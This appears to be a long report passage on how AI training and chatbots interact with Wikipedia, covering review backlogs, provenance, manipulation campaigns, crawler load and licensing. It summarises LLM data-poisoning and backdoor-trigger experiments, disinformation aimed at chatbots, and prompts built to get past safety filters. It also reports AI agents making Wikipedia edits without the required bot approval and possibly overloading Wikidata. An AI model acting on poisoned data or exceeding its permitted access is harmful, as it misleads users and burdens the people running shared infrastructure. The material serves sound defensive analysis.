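Paid reviewers could clear a backlog. If checking one article takes half an hour, checking 5,000 takes 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work for one person. A foundation or an AI developer could afford that. Finding qualified people may be harder than funding them, and payment can make matters worse if it rewards volume. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors. Reviewers should therefore be paid for the time they spend checking or the faults they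 find, never by the article.

Developers can also leave a Wikipedia edition out of their training data. This protects the model immediately and needs nobody's agreement, but if the language has little other text online, the model may barely learn it. It also discards knowledge that exists nowhere else on Wikipedia. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, examined about 5.4 million research articles cited across 36 editions. Of these, 2.3 million, more than two fifths, are cited in the other 35 editions but not in the English one. The larger of these 35 editions tended to cite a higher proportion of works that no other edition cites, so Taylor's result supports keeping them more strongly than it supports keeping an edition of a few thousand translated stubs.

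The number of fluent, regular editors is a sensible basis for deciding how to treat each language edition. An edition with none should go back to the Incubator, and developers should leave it out of training data until it has some. An edition with a handful needs a limit on translations and money for reviewing. For large editions, excluding suspect pages makes more sense than excluding the whole language.

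### Keeping track of where text came from

Excluding suspect pages requires some record of how each page was produced. Wikipedia keeps unusually good records, but most of them are lost before its text reaches a model.

**Dated snapshots.** A copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains almost no chatbot text. The Wikimedia Foundation has published dumps for many years, and the Internet Archive has kept many of the old ones. These copies cost little to store, and nobody can contaminate them now. But they are out of date and preserve every error they contained when they were made. Training on a 2022 copy would bring back the chemist's wrong year, which editors have since corrected, along with the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese bot articles.

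Developers can make better use of old snapshots by comparing them with current text. If a sentence is the same in the 2022 copy and today's, a chatbot did not write it. Developers can then look more closely at sentences that are new or changed. This puts recent subjects at a disadvantage, since everything about an election in 2026 is new.

Edit tags like the ones WikiVault adds are the most direct evidence of machine-written text, but they mark only edits made with tools that apply them. They are also attached to edits, while developers train on articles. The dump that developers usually download contains the current text of each page, and the tags come in a separate file. To find which words in an article came from a tagged edit, a developer has to trace the text through every later change. The Foundation could save all developers this work by publishing the text with the origin of each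 passage marked, but keeping that version up to date would take computing power and staff time.

**Revision history.** Developers could also use the dates that help a reviewer expose a circular citation. A program could count a web page as independent support for a Wikipedia claim only if the page is older than the claim. This would rule out the blogger's biography of the chemist, but also honest later research, such as a historian's new book based on parish registers. The full revision history is many times larger than the current text, and it doesn't show whether the person who added a sentence got it from a chatbot.

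**Archives of the wider web.** Old copies of other sites at the Internet Archive and Common Crawl do the same job for sources. If a copy archived in 2015 gives the year as 1817, that year did not come from a chatbot. A missing copy proves little, because archives miss many pages. A page's own date is not enough, because anyone can publish an article today and date it 2015.

**Filtering by developers.** Detectors make too many mistakes to justify accusing an individual editor, but developers need less certainty to remove pages from a training set. The Pew Research Center found that about a third of English pages published since ChatGPT's release were machine-written. In a training set with that share, a detector that catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly removes 2% of human-written ones would cut the machine-written share to about 5%. By Turgeman and Tirer's result, filtering matters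 more when models generated over half of the new data, because below that point learning already proceeds at the best possible rate. If models had written 80% of the pages, the same detector would cut their share to 29%.

Filtering out machine-written text harms some subjects and writers more than others. A developer that removes 2% of all pages will still have plenty about Paris, but it may lose the only good source on a little-known chemist. If detectors still flag second-language writers more often, those writers will lose more of their pages. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) identifies a related danger for communities with little data. If they judge synthetic text only against their own small, narrow sample, they discard whatever looks unfamiliar, which speeds up the loss of variety that the filter is meant to prevent.

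Filtering out machine-written text also does little to stop the factual loop, because a person who copies 1871 from a chatbot into their own prose produces a human-written page. Tracking corrections would work better against copied errors. A program can compare two snapshots of Wikipedia, list every date and number that editors have changed, and search the rest of the training data for the old value next to the same name. It would find the blog that still gives the chemist's birth year as 1871, and the developer could remove that page or give it less weight. Somebody would have to check the list first, since an edit can replace a correct year with a wrong one.

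## Resisting deliberate falsification and outside pressure

Some people deliberately replace correct statements in articles with wrong or slanted ones. Language models make such edits more useful to them, because a chatbot can repeat the altered version even after editors have restored the original. People who read it in a chatbot's answer usually can't check the edit history, where a reader of the article could see that the wording is a day old and disputed.

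Several groups have a reason to try:

- *Paid editors* work for companies, governments and rich individuals who want a more flattering article.
- *State-linked networks* publish propaganda in bulk, and some of it ends up in Wikipedia's footnotes or in AI search results.
- *Political campaigners and advocacy groups* want an article to match their message, and may break no rule in getting there.
- *Owners of rival encyclopedias* can publish their own version for models to read, without persuading any Wikipedia editor.

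### Edits before an election and edits for hire

*Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that on 21 September 2026 an account called 4hgoat rewrote the "Political positions" section of the article on Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate in Arizona's 1st congressional district. The edit removed a description of Shah as a "moderate Democrat" and added that he had taken part in a 2019 panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America. A week later the account added that opponents had described him as a socialist. An administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October, after the article had received about 10,800 views.

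Administrators have since blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts for sockpuppetry, in which people use several accounts while posing as someone else. Some of the accounts shared devices and locations. Others tried to restore the deleted text minutes or hours after an earlier account was blocked. In the ten weeks before the midterm elections, nine of the accounts made 163 edits to articles related to competitive races. The edits to Shah's article matched the Republican Party's attacks, but that doesn't establish who ran the accounts.

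Much of what 4hgoat added may well be true. Shah's opponents did use the word "socialist", so a model could repeat the sentence without error, and a citation checker would pass it. The edit did most of its damage by removing text, which only someone comparing versions would notice.

Paid editing is usually less visible. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, reported that the PR firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to change clients' Wikipedia articles without disclosing it. Wilmot writes in the Bureau's newsletter, *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, that this violates both the site's terms and the PR profession's code of conduct. One client was Qatar, which gave Portland a contract in 2013, when the coming World Cup had drawn attention to its human rights record, according to The Jerusalem Post. Citizen Lab's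 *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes the researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that small edits "punch above their weight" because they are hardly noticeable.

### How far the Pravda network has got

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, much of it machine-translated. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, cites counts of more than 190 sites in February 2024 and 3.6 million articles that year. Several research groups suspect the network of aiming this material at AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

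Some of this material has reached Wikipedia. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. The Russian and Ukrainian editions had 79% of the links, and the English edition had 133. DFRLab interprets the timing and overlaps as signs of a strategy, but the count doesn't show who added the links. An editor could easily have mistaken the most-cited site, an old one about Crimea, for local news.

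Researchers disagree much more about chatbots. The argument began in March 2025 with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit, first reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots, many times each, and found a rate of 5%. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different source, a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a rate of 16.6%.

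| Test | Material | Answers that repeated the claims or lent them support |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network claims, ten chatbots | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from ten articles, five models | 16.6% |

Much of the spread comes from how each group chose its questions and counted the answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Their own figure is also sensitive to the choice of prompts and models. Each prompt accounts for almost 8% of the answers, so swapping one could have doubled the result, and Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 bad answers. Demos counted any answer that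 treated the organisation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate, which is a broader test than repeating a claim. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a model that was never in the public ChatGPT and that OpenAI has since retired.

Every test began with a question about a known false story, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, found that popular models rarely cite the network's links.

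Demos also found that 30.9% of answers discussed the subject without revealing that a sanctioned source was behind it. Readers of those answers have no reason to doubt them.

Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than grooming. In their test, all 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites came from narrow prompts about details missing from mainstream coverage, not from prompts about broad claims that the press had debunked. They argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to all kinds of prompts.

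That inference is weaker than it looks, because a deliberate campaign would produce the same pattern. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot has the best chance on a subject that nobody else has written about. The paper concedes that some voids may be artificial. In either case, part of the remedy is a well-sourced encyclopedia article on the obscure subject, which gives the chatbot something better to find.

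### What small amounts of false text do in training

Propaganda in search results is fairly easy to block once somebody has identified the site. Text that a model has already learned is harder to remove, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) argues that the training supply is already compromised. Common Crawl held 37 English Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if one monthly crawl of 2 billion items had contained all 40,000, they would have been 0.002% of it.

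DFRLab then gave a Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentence of known articles to see whether it could continue them. It reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce text from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Being in the archive therefore does not guarantee that a text gets into a model. Most Pravda articles are newer than the model's training data, so the test could not show whether any model has learned from the network. A model that can continue an article from memory also would not necessarily assert its claims when asked.

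Controlled experiments show cause and effect more clearly. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) trained small models on ordinary text after replacing a small fraction of it with medical misinformation. When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with false text about vaccines, a 4-billion-parameter model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The altered models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would not have noticed the problem.

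DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute. They found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to affect models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text the models were trained on. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, which is very different from teaching them a false belief that they will state in answer to ordinary questions.

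The two results have different implications for Wikipedia. If an attack's success depends on the *share* of training text that is false, 0.001% of Olmo 3's training mix would be roughly 60 million tokens. That equals more than 2% of its Wikipedia text, and nobody could falsify that much unnoticed. If a fixed *number* of documents is enough, the size of the training set offers little protection. It is still unclear which of these holds for false facts in the largest models, and the answer probably depends on how much true text about the same subject the model was trained on. Neither study altered Wikipedia or showed that anyone had carried out such an attack on a commercial model.

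True text can also change a model's predictions. A volunteer group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians has made 125 edits that add factual material on animal welfare to articles about companies and politicians. When researchers further trained a one-billion-parameter model on those passages, it got better at predicting text about animal welfare but not text on other subjects. They did not test how it would answer users' questions. The edits complied with Wikipedia's rules, so any objection to them has to be about balance.

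### Defences and what each one costs

Page protection lets an administrator restrict editing of an article to accounts with some history. On English Wikipedia, one strict level requires an account to be at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits. This stops most throwaway accounts, but it also shuts out a newcomer who has spotted a wrong date. Requiring an account to edit is a much milder barrier. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2021) studied 136 wikis that introduced this requirement and found that the wikis lost good contributions along with bad ones.

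German Wikipedia already reviews newcomers' edits before publishing them. The edits have to wait in a queue, and reviewers mostly look for obvious vandalism, so a calm, sourced edit like 4hgoat's might have passed.

Conflict-of-interest rules require editors to disclose when a client is paying them. Honest PR staff comply and propose their changes on the talk page, where volunteers have to review them without pay. Portland's middlemen did not disclose that they were being paid.

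**Delayed snapshots.** Delaying the use of a snapshot helps only if the developer checks which edits survived the delay. The rewritten section on Shah stood for 17 days, so a developer who downloaded Wikipedia on a random date that year had about a 1 in 20 chance of catching it. Using a month-old copy doesn't change those odds, because it only shifts the date. A better rule is to keep the latest wording that has stood for at least 30 days, which would have preserved "moderate Democrat" throughout. But it would also keep the chemist's wrong birth year for a month after an editor corrected it, and would leave out last week's election result. It also fails on pages that nobody watches, where a false claim can last 30 days.

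A developer can compare a Wikipedia article with its past revisions, other language editions and other encyclopedias, and check the sources when they disagree. Agreement is less informative, because language editions translate from one another and other encyclopedias copy Wikipedia. The comparison also takes computing time for every article.

Tilde's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their model's training text. This takes little effort, but a blocklist misses new sites and Wikipedia sentences that repeat the network's claims in an editor's own words.

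A combination of measures seems best, with the strict ones limited to articles that someone has a reason to attack, such as those on candidates before an election. Wikipedia's openness also helps. *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) recommends the site's public investigations to journalists as a source of leads. No AI developer publishes anything comparable about attempts to influence its models.

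### Pressure on the people who edit

Frightening editors can be easier than outarguing them. In August 2025, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organised manipulation of Wikipedia. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025), they asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records about volunteers whom the site had caught breaking its rules. CADE's *US lawmakers launch inquiry into alleged Wikipedia manipulation by foreign actors* gives the deadline as 10 September 2025.

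Common Dreams' *GOP Investigation Pressures Wikipedia to Reveal Identities of Editors Accused of 'Bias'* links the Republican investigation to a plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to "identify and target Wikipedia editors". Concern about who edits Wikipedia comes from both parties. The office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat, published a letter asking in what cases Wikipedia verifies the identities of frequent editors and requesting answers by April 2025.

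In India, the news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation in 2024 for 20 million rupees (about $240,000) over how English Wikipedia described the agency. A judge at the Delhi High Court ordered the Foundation to reveal who had made the edits, and warned that the court could ask the government to block Wikipedia. A later compromise let the Foundation deliver the court papers to the editors without naming them publicly. The court also made the Foundation take down a separate article about the lawsuit, but India's Supreme Court set that order aside in May 2025. The defamation case continues.

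The British dispute concerns the Online Safety Act, which places extra duties on the largest websites. If the regulator, Ofcom, put Wikipedia in the law's strictest category, the site would have to let users verify their identity and filter out anyone who had not. The Foundation feared that vandals could then stop anonymous volunteers from correcting their edits. The High Court dismissed its challenge in August 2025, but added that the ruling did not give Ofcom and the government permission to significantly impede Wikipedia's work.

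The risks are greater in other countries. AFP's *Wikimedia disputes activist claims of Saudi 'infiltration'* (2023) reports that two rights groups accused the Saudi government of infiltrating Wikipedia's team in the region. The Wikimedia Foundation disputed this. The groups also said Saudi Arabia had jailed two volunteer administrators.

Losing anonymity changes who edits as well as how many people do. An editor who lives under the government in question, or whose employer might read the article, has the most to lose by being identified. Those who remain are more likely to live abroad or to agree with the people in power. Forte, Andalibi and Greenstadt (2017), in *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration*, interviewed 23 Wikipedia editors and users of the anonymity network Tor. The interviewees described fearing harassment, violence and job loss, and limiting what they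 contributed. The sample is too small to estimate how many editors a disclosure rule would drive away, and nobody seems to have measured that directly.

A real-name rule for Wikipedia editors would do most harm to volunteers who aren't editing for a client. There is a real case for such a rule, since paid editors benefit from anonymity. The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that anonymous editing has softened Wikipedia's description of Al Jazeera, which the US Justice Department considers to be under Qatar's control. But administrators connected 4hgoat's accounts through devices, locations and behaviour, without publishing anyone's name. A real-name rule would not have exposed Portland, since a middleman can register truthfully and still hide the client.

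### Encyclopedias that belong to one company

Elon Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", launched Grokipedia in October 2025. The Chinese search company Baidu followed in January 2026 with BaiduWiki, an international version of its encyclopedia Baidu Baike.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | BaiduWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Volunteers | Musk's AI model Grok, partly by adapting Wikipedia | AI tools that translate articles from Baidu Baike |
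| Who decides | Editors, by consensus | Grok, under its owner SpaceXAI | Baidu |
| How a reader fixes an error | Edits the page | Logs in and suggests a change, which Grok accepts or declines | Registers and edits, on Baidu's terms |
| Size | Over 7 million articles in English | Over 5.6 million in early 2026 | About 1 million entries in five languages |

Grokipedia stopped carrying out readers' correction requests in March 2026 and resumed only in September. In the meantime, a person with a false claim in their article could do nothing about it. The journalist Bill Adair found two Grokipedia entries under his name, one of which mixed his career with a baseball coach's. Wikipedia was also slow to undo the rewrite of Shah's article, taking 17 days, but any of thousands of people could have done it.

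*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the sources cited by Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to frequently cited outlets. "Generally unreliable" sources made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, against about 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Of the Grokipedia articles not published under Wikipedia's licence, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Blacklisted sources were still only 0.1% of all Grokipedia's citations. Critics who think Wikipedia's ratings are biased will not accept this measure, but a few disputed ratings could hardly explain so large a gap.

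Adair dislikes Grokipedia's style but thinks it can add context and balance that Wikipedia lacks. However, it isn't an independent check on Wikipedia. In Grokipedia's early months, Musk said the team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. Grok also draws on Wikipedia for much of its data, according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). If both sites give the same date, they may be relying on a single source.

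In January 2026 *The Guardian* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, and *The Verge* found that Google's AI products, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity did too, mostly for obscure questions. Grokipedia's visibility in Google's results and AI answers dropped sharply in February. Wikipedia's editors have ruled that articles should not normally cite it, which makes its errors less likely to enter Wikipedia through citations.

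Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of BaiduWiki's sources or of how often chatbots cite it. Baidu has to obey Chinese censorship, and the Chinese government has blocked every edition of Wikipedia since 2019, so developers should expect BaiduWiki's articles on Chinese politics to omit the most.

### Whether Wikipedia is biased

Some evidence supports Musk's complaint. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics in Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward Democratic language, but the difference shrank as articles gathered more revisions. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (David Rozado, 2024), written for the conservative Manhattan Institute, found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention right-wing American politicians more negatively than left-wing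 ones. It also found signs of the same associations in an OpenAI language model.

Neither method establishes what a neutral article would contain. An article's wording can favor one party because its sources do, and negative sentences about a politician may be accurate. The disagreement is largely about the standard, since Wikipedia requires articles to present views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, while many critics want closer to equal space for each side. They also argue that editors rate too many right-wing outlets as unreliable, which would bias even articles that follow the rule correctly.

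Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became a critic of the site, tried in 2026 to start a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" to change how it represents viewpoints. Editors barred Sanger in June. Britta Gustafson, a long-standing editor, writes in Techdirt that the proposal itself broke no rules, but that Sanger's recruiting of followers violated rules meant to keep discussions fair. Gustafson thinks the existing rules already allow balanced articles, given enough patient research, but admits that less prominent articles don't consistently get that research. This fits Greenstein and Zhu's finding about revisions and suggests that bias will worsen as the number of editors shrinks.

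In the dispute over Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians, both sides make accusations. *Damage Done*, an October 2026 report from the ADL, a Jewish civil rights group, says that anti-Israel bias persists and that nobody has reviewed the work of editors whom Wikipedia banned. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) alleges campaigns to expose and intimidate editors, and names the ADL among those responsible. Both organisations are parties to the dispute. Complaints from opposite sides don't prove that Wikipedia is neutral, because both could be right about different articles.

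The ADL's point about banned editors is the easiest to test. A ban for bad conduct is a good reason to check an editor's text, though it doesn't make the text false. Reviewers from both camps could check a random sample of the passages that still stand, without knowing who wrote them, and judge whether each one follows its sources and whether it leaves out anything important in them.

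## Setting the terms on which AI companies use the commons

Defending articles against manipulation takes volunteers' time and donors' money, and AI companies can use the result without contributing either. Wikipedia's licence permits that. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by Wikimedia Foundation staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), sums up the Foundation's view: "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." Because the Foundation runs the servers, it can decide how fast companies may download the text, what to charge for extra service and what to ask for in return.

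### Measuring the load

Mueller and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia's sites had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from programs collecting pictures for AI models. In a later presentation, the Wikimedia Foundation shortened this to a 50% increase in "bandwidth usage", but the figure covers only multimedia, so it doesn't measure how much article text companies take.

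A higher everyday load leaves less spare capacity for sudden surges in traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article had over 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of the Foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour.

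Bots also cost the Foundation more per page than people do, because they request more pages that aren't cached nearby. The Foundation keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers, and these copies usually serve requests for popular articles. If nobody nearby has requested a page in a while, the request has to go to a core data centre, which is much more expensive. People tend to read the same articles, while crawlers request everything, including articles few people read.

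Bots make about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this expensive traffic. Take 1,000 views and suppose that 100 of them are expensive. Bots make 350 of the views and 65 of the expensive ones, so 18.6% of their views are expensive. People make the other 650 views and 35 expensive ones, or 5.4%. A bot's view is therefore about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive:

(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4

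The ratio does not depend on the assumed figure of 100. If bots requested expensive pages at the same rate as people, they would make 19 expensive views instead of 65. So about 70% of their cost comes from which pages they request, and the rest from how many they request. The ratio is rough because some bots pass as human readers in the page-view count. If bots actually made 40% of views, the ratio would fall to 2.8.

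Smaller stewards are much less able to handle crawler traffic. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research database that runs on the same software as Wikidata. By the end of September 2025 it was receiving about a million requests a day, or 12 a second, on a server with 8 gigabytes of memory. Crawlers that follow every link on such a site keep requesting old versions of the same page and comparisons between them. The server slowed down and needed reboots.

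### Limiting crawlers without blocking allies

The easiest way for a site to limit crawlers is to list the pages they should leave alone in a robots.txt file, but compliance is voluntary. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions on their institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

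The Foundation found crawlers following links it had excluded and getting around its rate limits. Sometimes the company responsible doesn't know, because several of its teams are collecting the same data. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) quotes Drew DeVault, founder of the software site SourceHut, who titled his complaint to AI companies "Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face".

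The worst offenders disguise their crawling. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dr Strangebot* (2026) describes scrapers that use residential proxies, which send requests through devices in people's homes. This makes a crawl look like thousands of separate readers, each well below any limit.

A refusal in robots.txt therefore stops only the crawlers that obey it, and it can make answers worse. If Wikipedia refused all AI crawlers, the companies that complied would have to rely on other sites, including those that copied the chemist's wrong birth year, 1871, before Wikipedia's editors corrected it. A general refusal makes little sense for an encyclopedia that wants people to have accurate information.

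Limits that reward users for identifying themselves are more promising. On 2 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced new limits on its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. About 33% of API requests came from programs that didn't properly identify themselves. The Foundation first set a low limit for anonymous requests and planned higher limits for identified users. For now, it exempted tools on its own cloud service and bots that the communities had approved.

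The new limits did not prevent a serious overload two months later. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the public service for querying Wikidata was overloaded from 7 to 11 May, and half of outside requests timed out at the peak. Engineers based emergency limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests, but the sample missed one of the scrapers. Somebody found that scraper only on 11 May, by reading the logs by hand. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator records that rate limiting reduced the timeouts, but the servers in one data centre kept falling further behind on updates.

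Six servers were still returning data more than 20 hours old. If an editor had corrected the chemist's birth year in Wikidata that morning, a program querying one of these servers in the evening would still have received 1871. Controlling crawlers therefore helps accuracy as well as the budget.

In October the Foundation said OpenAI's agents had visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, and that this traffic may have contributed to the outage. The link is unproven, because the Foundation's incident review attributes the outage to scrapers without naming a company. OpenAI replied that it was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that the agents made edits without the approval bots need. Some of these edits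 were apparently attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites.

Emergency limits also affect people who help. In January 2026, a block on scrapers rejected someone whose program made two requests an hour. The operator of a Wikidata mirror, a copy that must stay up to date with the original, wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that the Foundation had throttled its updates and not answered several emails. Users of a throttled mirror get outdated facts. OpenRefine's *Wikidata reconciliation service* (2026) notes that 44% of respondents to a survey of OpenRefine users match their data against Wikidata with the software, which now has to adapt to the new limits. Tools like this help people find wrong dates, so a badly designed limit can also reduce accuracy.

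The same applies to limits on other websites. Tori Noble argues in Techdirt that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive all depend on automated access to public pages. Wikimedia Foundation's *Don't Blink* (2026) reports that the Archive's Lila Bailey asked at a Washington conference for remedies that still allow the web to be preserved. Wikipedia has a direct interest in this because its editors rely on the Archive's copies.

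Setting stricter limits on requests that put more load on the server avoids some of this harm. Crossref, a nonprofit that keeps records of scholarly publications, adopted such a system in July 2026. It kept a high limit for looking up a single publication and set a lower one for searches that return many records (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). An editor checking whether a reference exists would hardly notice the change.

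A steward should also make sure there is a better way to get the data. In a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that the Foundation had published no complete download of its media files for over a decade. A company that wanted all 144 million files had no considerate way to get them. At the time, the Foundation asked robots to stay under 25 megabits a second. If the average file is 4 megabytes, downloading the collection at that speed would take almost six years.

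Mueller replied that a bulk download would help researchers but not necessarily stop companies, which also scrape text that the Foundation already offers in bulk. The companies want one tool that works on every website. Both views are probably right, and the better download is still worth having, because a steward can hardly call scraping irresponsible without offering an alternative.

### Offering a paid channel

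Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Foundation launched in 2021, sells companies a faster and more reliable supply of the same content that everyone else can use for free. Customers can get complete copies, look up single articles or receive a continuous stream of changes, in a format easier for programs to read. Google was the first paying customer. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that the company had earlier donated over $10 million to the Foundation and could have stopped donating at any time.

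In January 2026 the Foundation announced that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too. Their prices and terms are not public. Kitson reports that Wales told AFP in June that "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money" and that the Foundation was starting to block companies that misbehaved. Selling access and blocking misuse support each other, since few companies will pay for a service if they can scrape the same pages without consequences.

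Revenue from Enterprise is still modest. The Foundation's accounts for the year to June 2025 list a little over $8 million from it, about 4% of total revenue of roughly $209 million. Most of the January customers' payments will appear only in later accounts.

The speed of the service matters more for accuracy than the income does. A company that receives every change within minutes can stop repeating 1871 on the day an editor corrects it. Enterprise also estimates how likely an edit is to be reverted, which a customer could use to hold back a suspicious change to a politician's article. But buying a fast feed doesn't oblige a company to use it well. The Foundation could require customers by contract to update their search indexes within, say, a day, and to report how long corrections take.

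### Whether the deals are enclosure

Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue in *Mining the commons* that the deals look "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the process by which landowners fenced off shared fields for private gain. Volunteers supply the material, and AI companies turn it into proprietary models and keep the profits. A foundation that comes to rely on a few large customers may adjust its plans to suit them, since each could threaten to leave.

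Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*, uses the word "enclosure" for the pressure that AI companies' demand for data puts on web archives, free software directories and open science repositories.

The obvious reply is that Wikipedia is still open to everyone. Its text has the same free licence as before, anyone can download it, and Enterprise customers get no exclusive rights. Khattar and Kostakis also wrongly date the Foundation's pursuit of paid deals to Wales's public appeal in November 2025, when Google had already been paying for years.

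They accept much of this, though. They see charging heavy commercial users as "a minimal condition for reciprocity", not as enclosure. In their view, it becomes enclosure when the terms are secret, a few companies supply most of the money and the community has no real say.

The reply also depends on free access remaining good enough to use. Wikipedia's editors have long valued the right to fork, which means copying the whole project and continuing it elsewhere if its host mismanages it. Downloads make this possible for the text, but copying the media files would take six years, so the right is of little practical use for them. If the Foundation kept tightening the free limits while its paying customers were unaffected, the critics would be right even though the licence hadn't changed.

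Khattar and Kostakis suggest several safeguards:

- **A cap on any one client's or industry's share of the budget.** The Foundation's board has said it will keep planned Enterprise revenue below 30% of the total. That is over seven times the current amount, and it doesn't limit any single customer. With all the customers together at about 4%, no company has much financial power over the Foundation yet, so this is a good time to adopt a stricter cap.
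- **Money reserved for small language editions, community governance and support for contributors.** A tenth of last year's Enterprise income is about $800,000. At $20 an hour, it would pay for 40,000 hours of reviewing, enough to check 80,000 articles at half an hour each.
- **Community oversight.** Editors can't judge contracts they haven't seen. A small elected panel could read them in confidence and publish each customer's rough share of revenue, what service it gets and whether it credits Wikipedia.

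Reserving money for small editions would improve accuracy the most, if there are fluent reviewers to hire. The cap and the oversight mainly protect editors' independence, which affects accuracy only if a customer starts wanting to influence what the articles say.

Khattar and Kostakis also want more public and philanthropic funding, and suggest a levy on heavy AI use. They warn against relying on donations alone, citing OpenSSL, software that protects much of the internet's traffic. The project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when a severe flaw became public in 2014, and the emergency funding that followed did not last.

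### Requiring credit

Wikipedia's CC BY-SA licence requires credit, but it covers much less of what a chatbot does than many editors assume. The licence is a permission under copyright, and copyright protects the way someone expresses a fact, not the fact. What a model owes therefore depends on what it puts in its answer:

| The answer contains | What CC BY-SA asks |
|---|---|
| Only the fact that the chemist was born in 1817 | Nothing |
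| A paraphrase of a paragraph | Uncertain; it depends on how much of the original expression survives |
| A paragraph copied word for word | Credit, usually a link to the article, and a notice of the licence |
| A translated or reworked paragraph | The same, plus a note of the changes, and the new version must carry the same licence |

The last three rows also assume that no exception to copyright applies, such as the right to quote. If an exception does apply, the user does not have to comply with the licence's terms.

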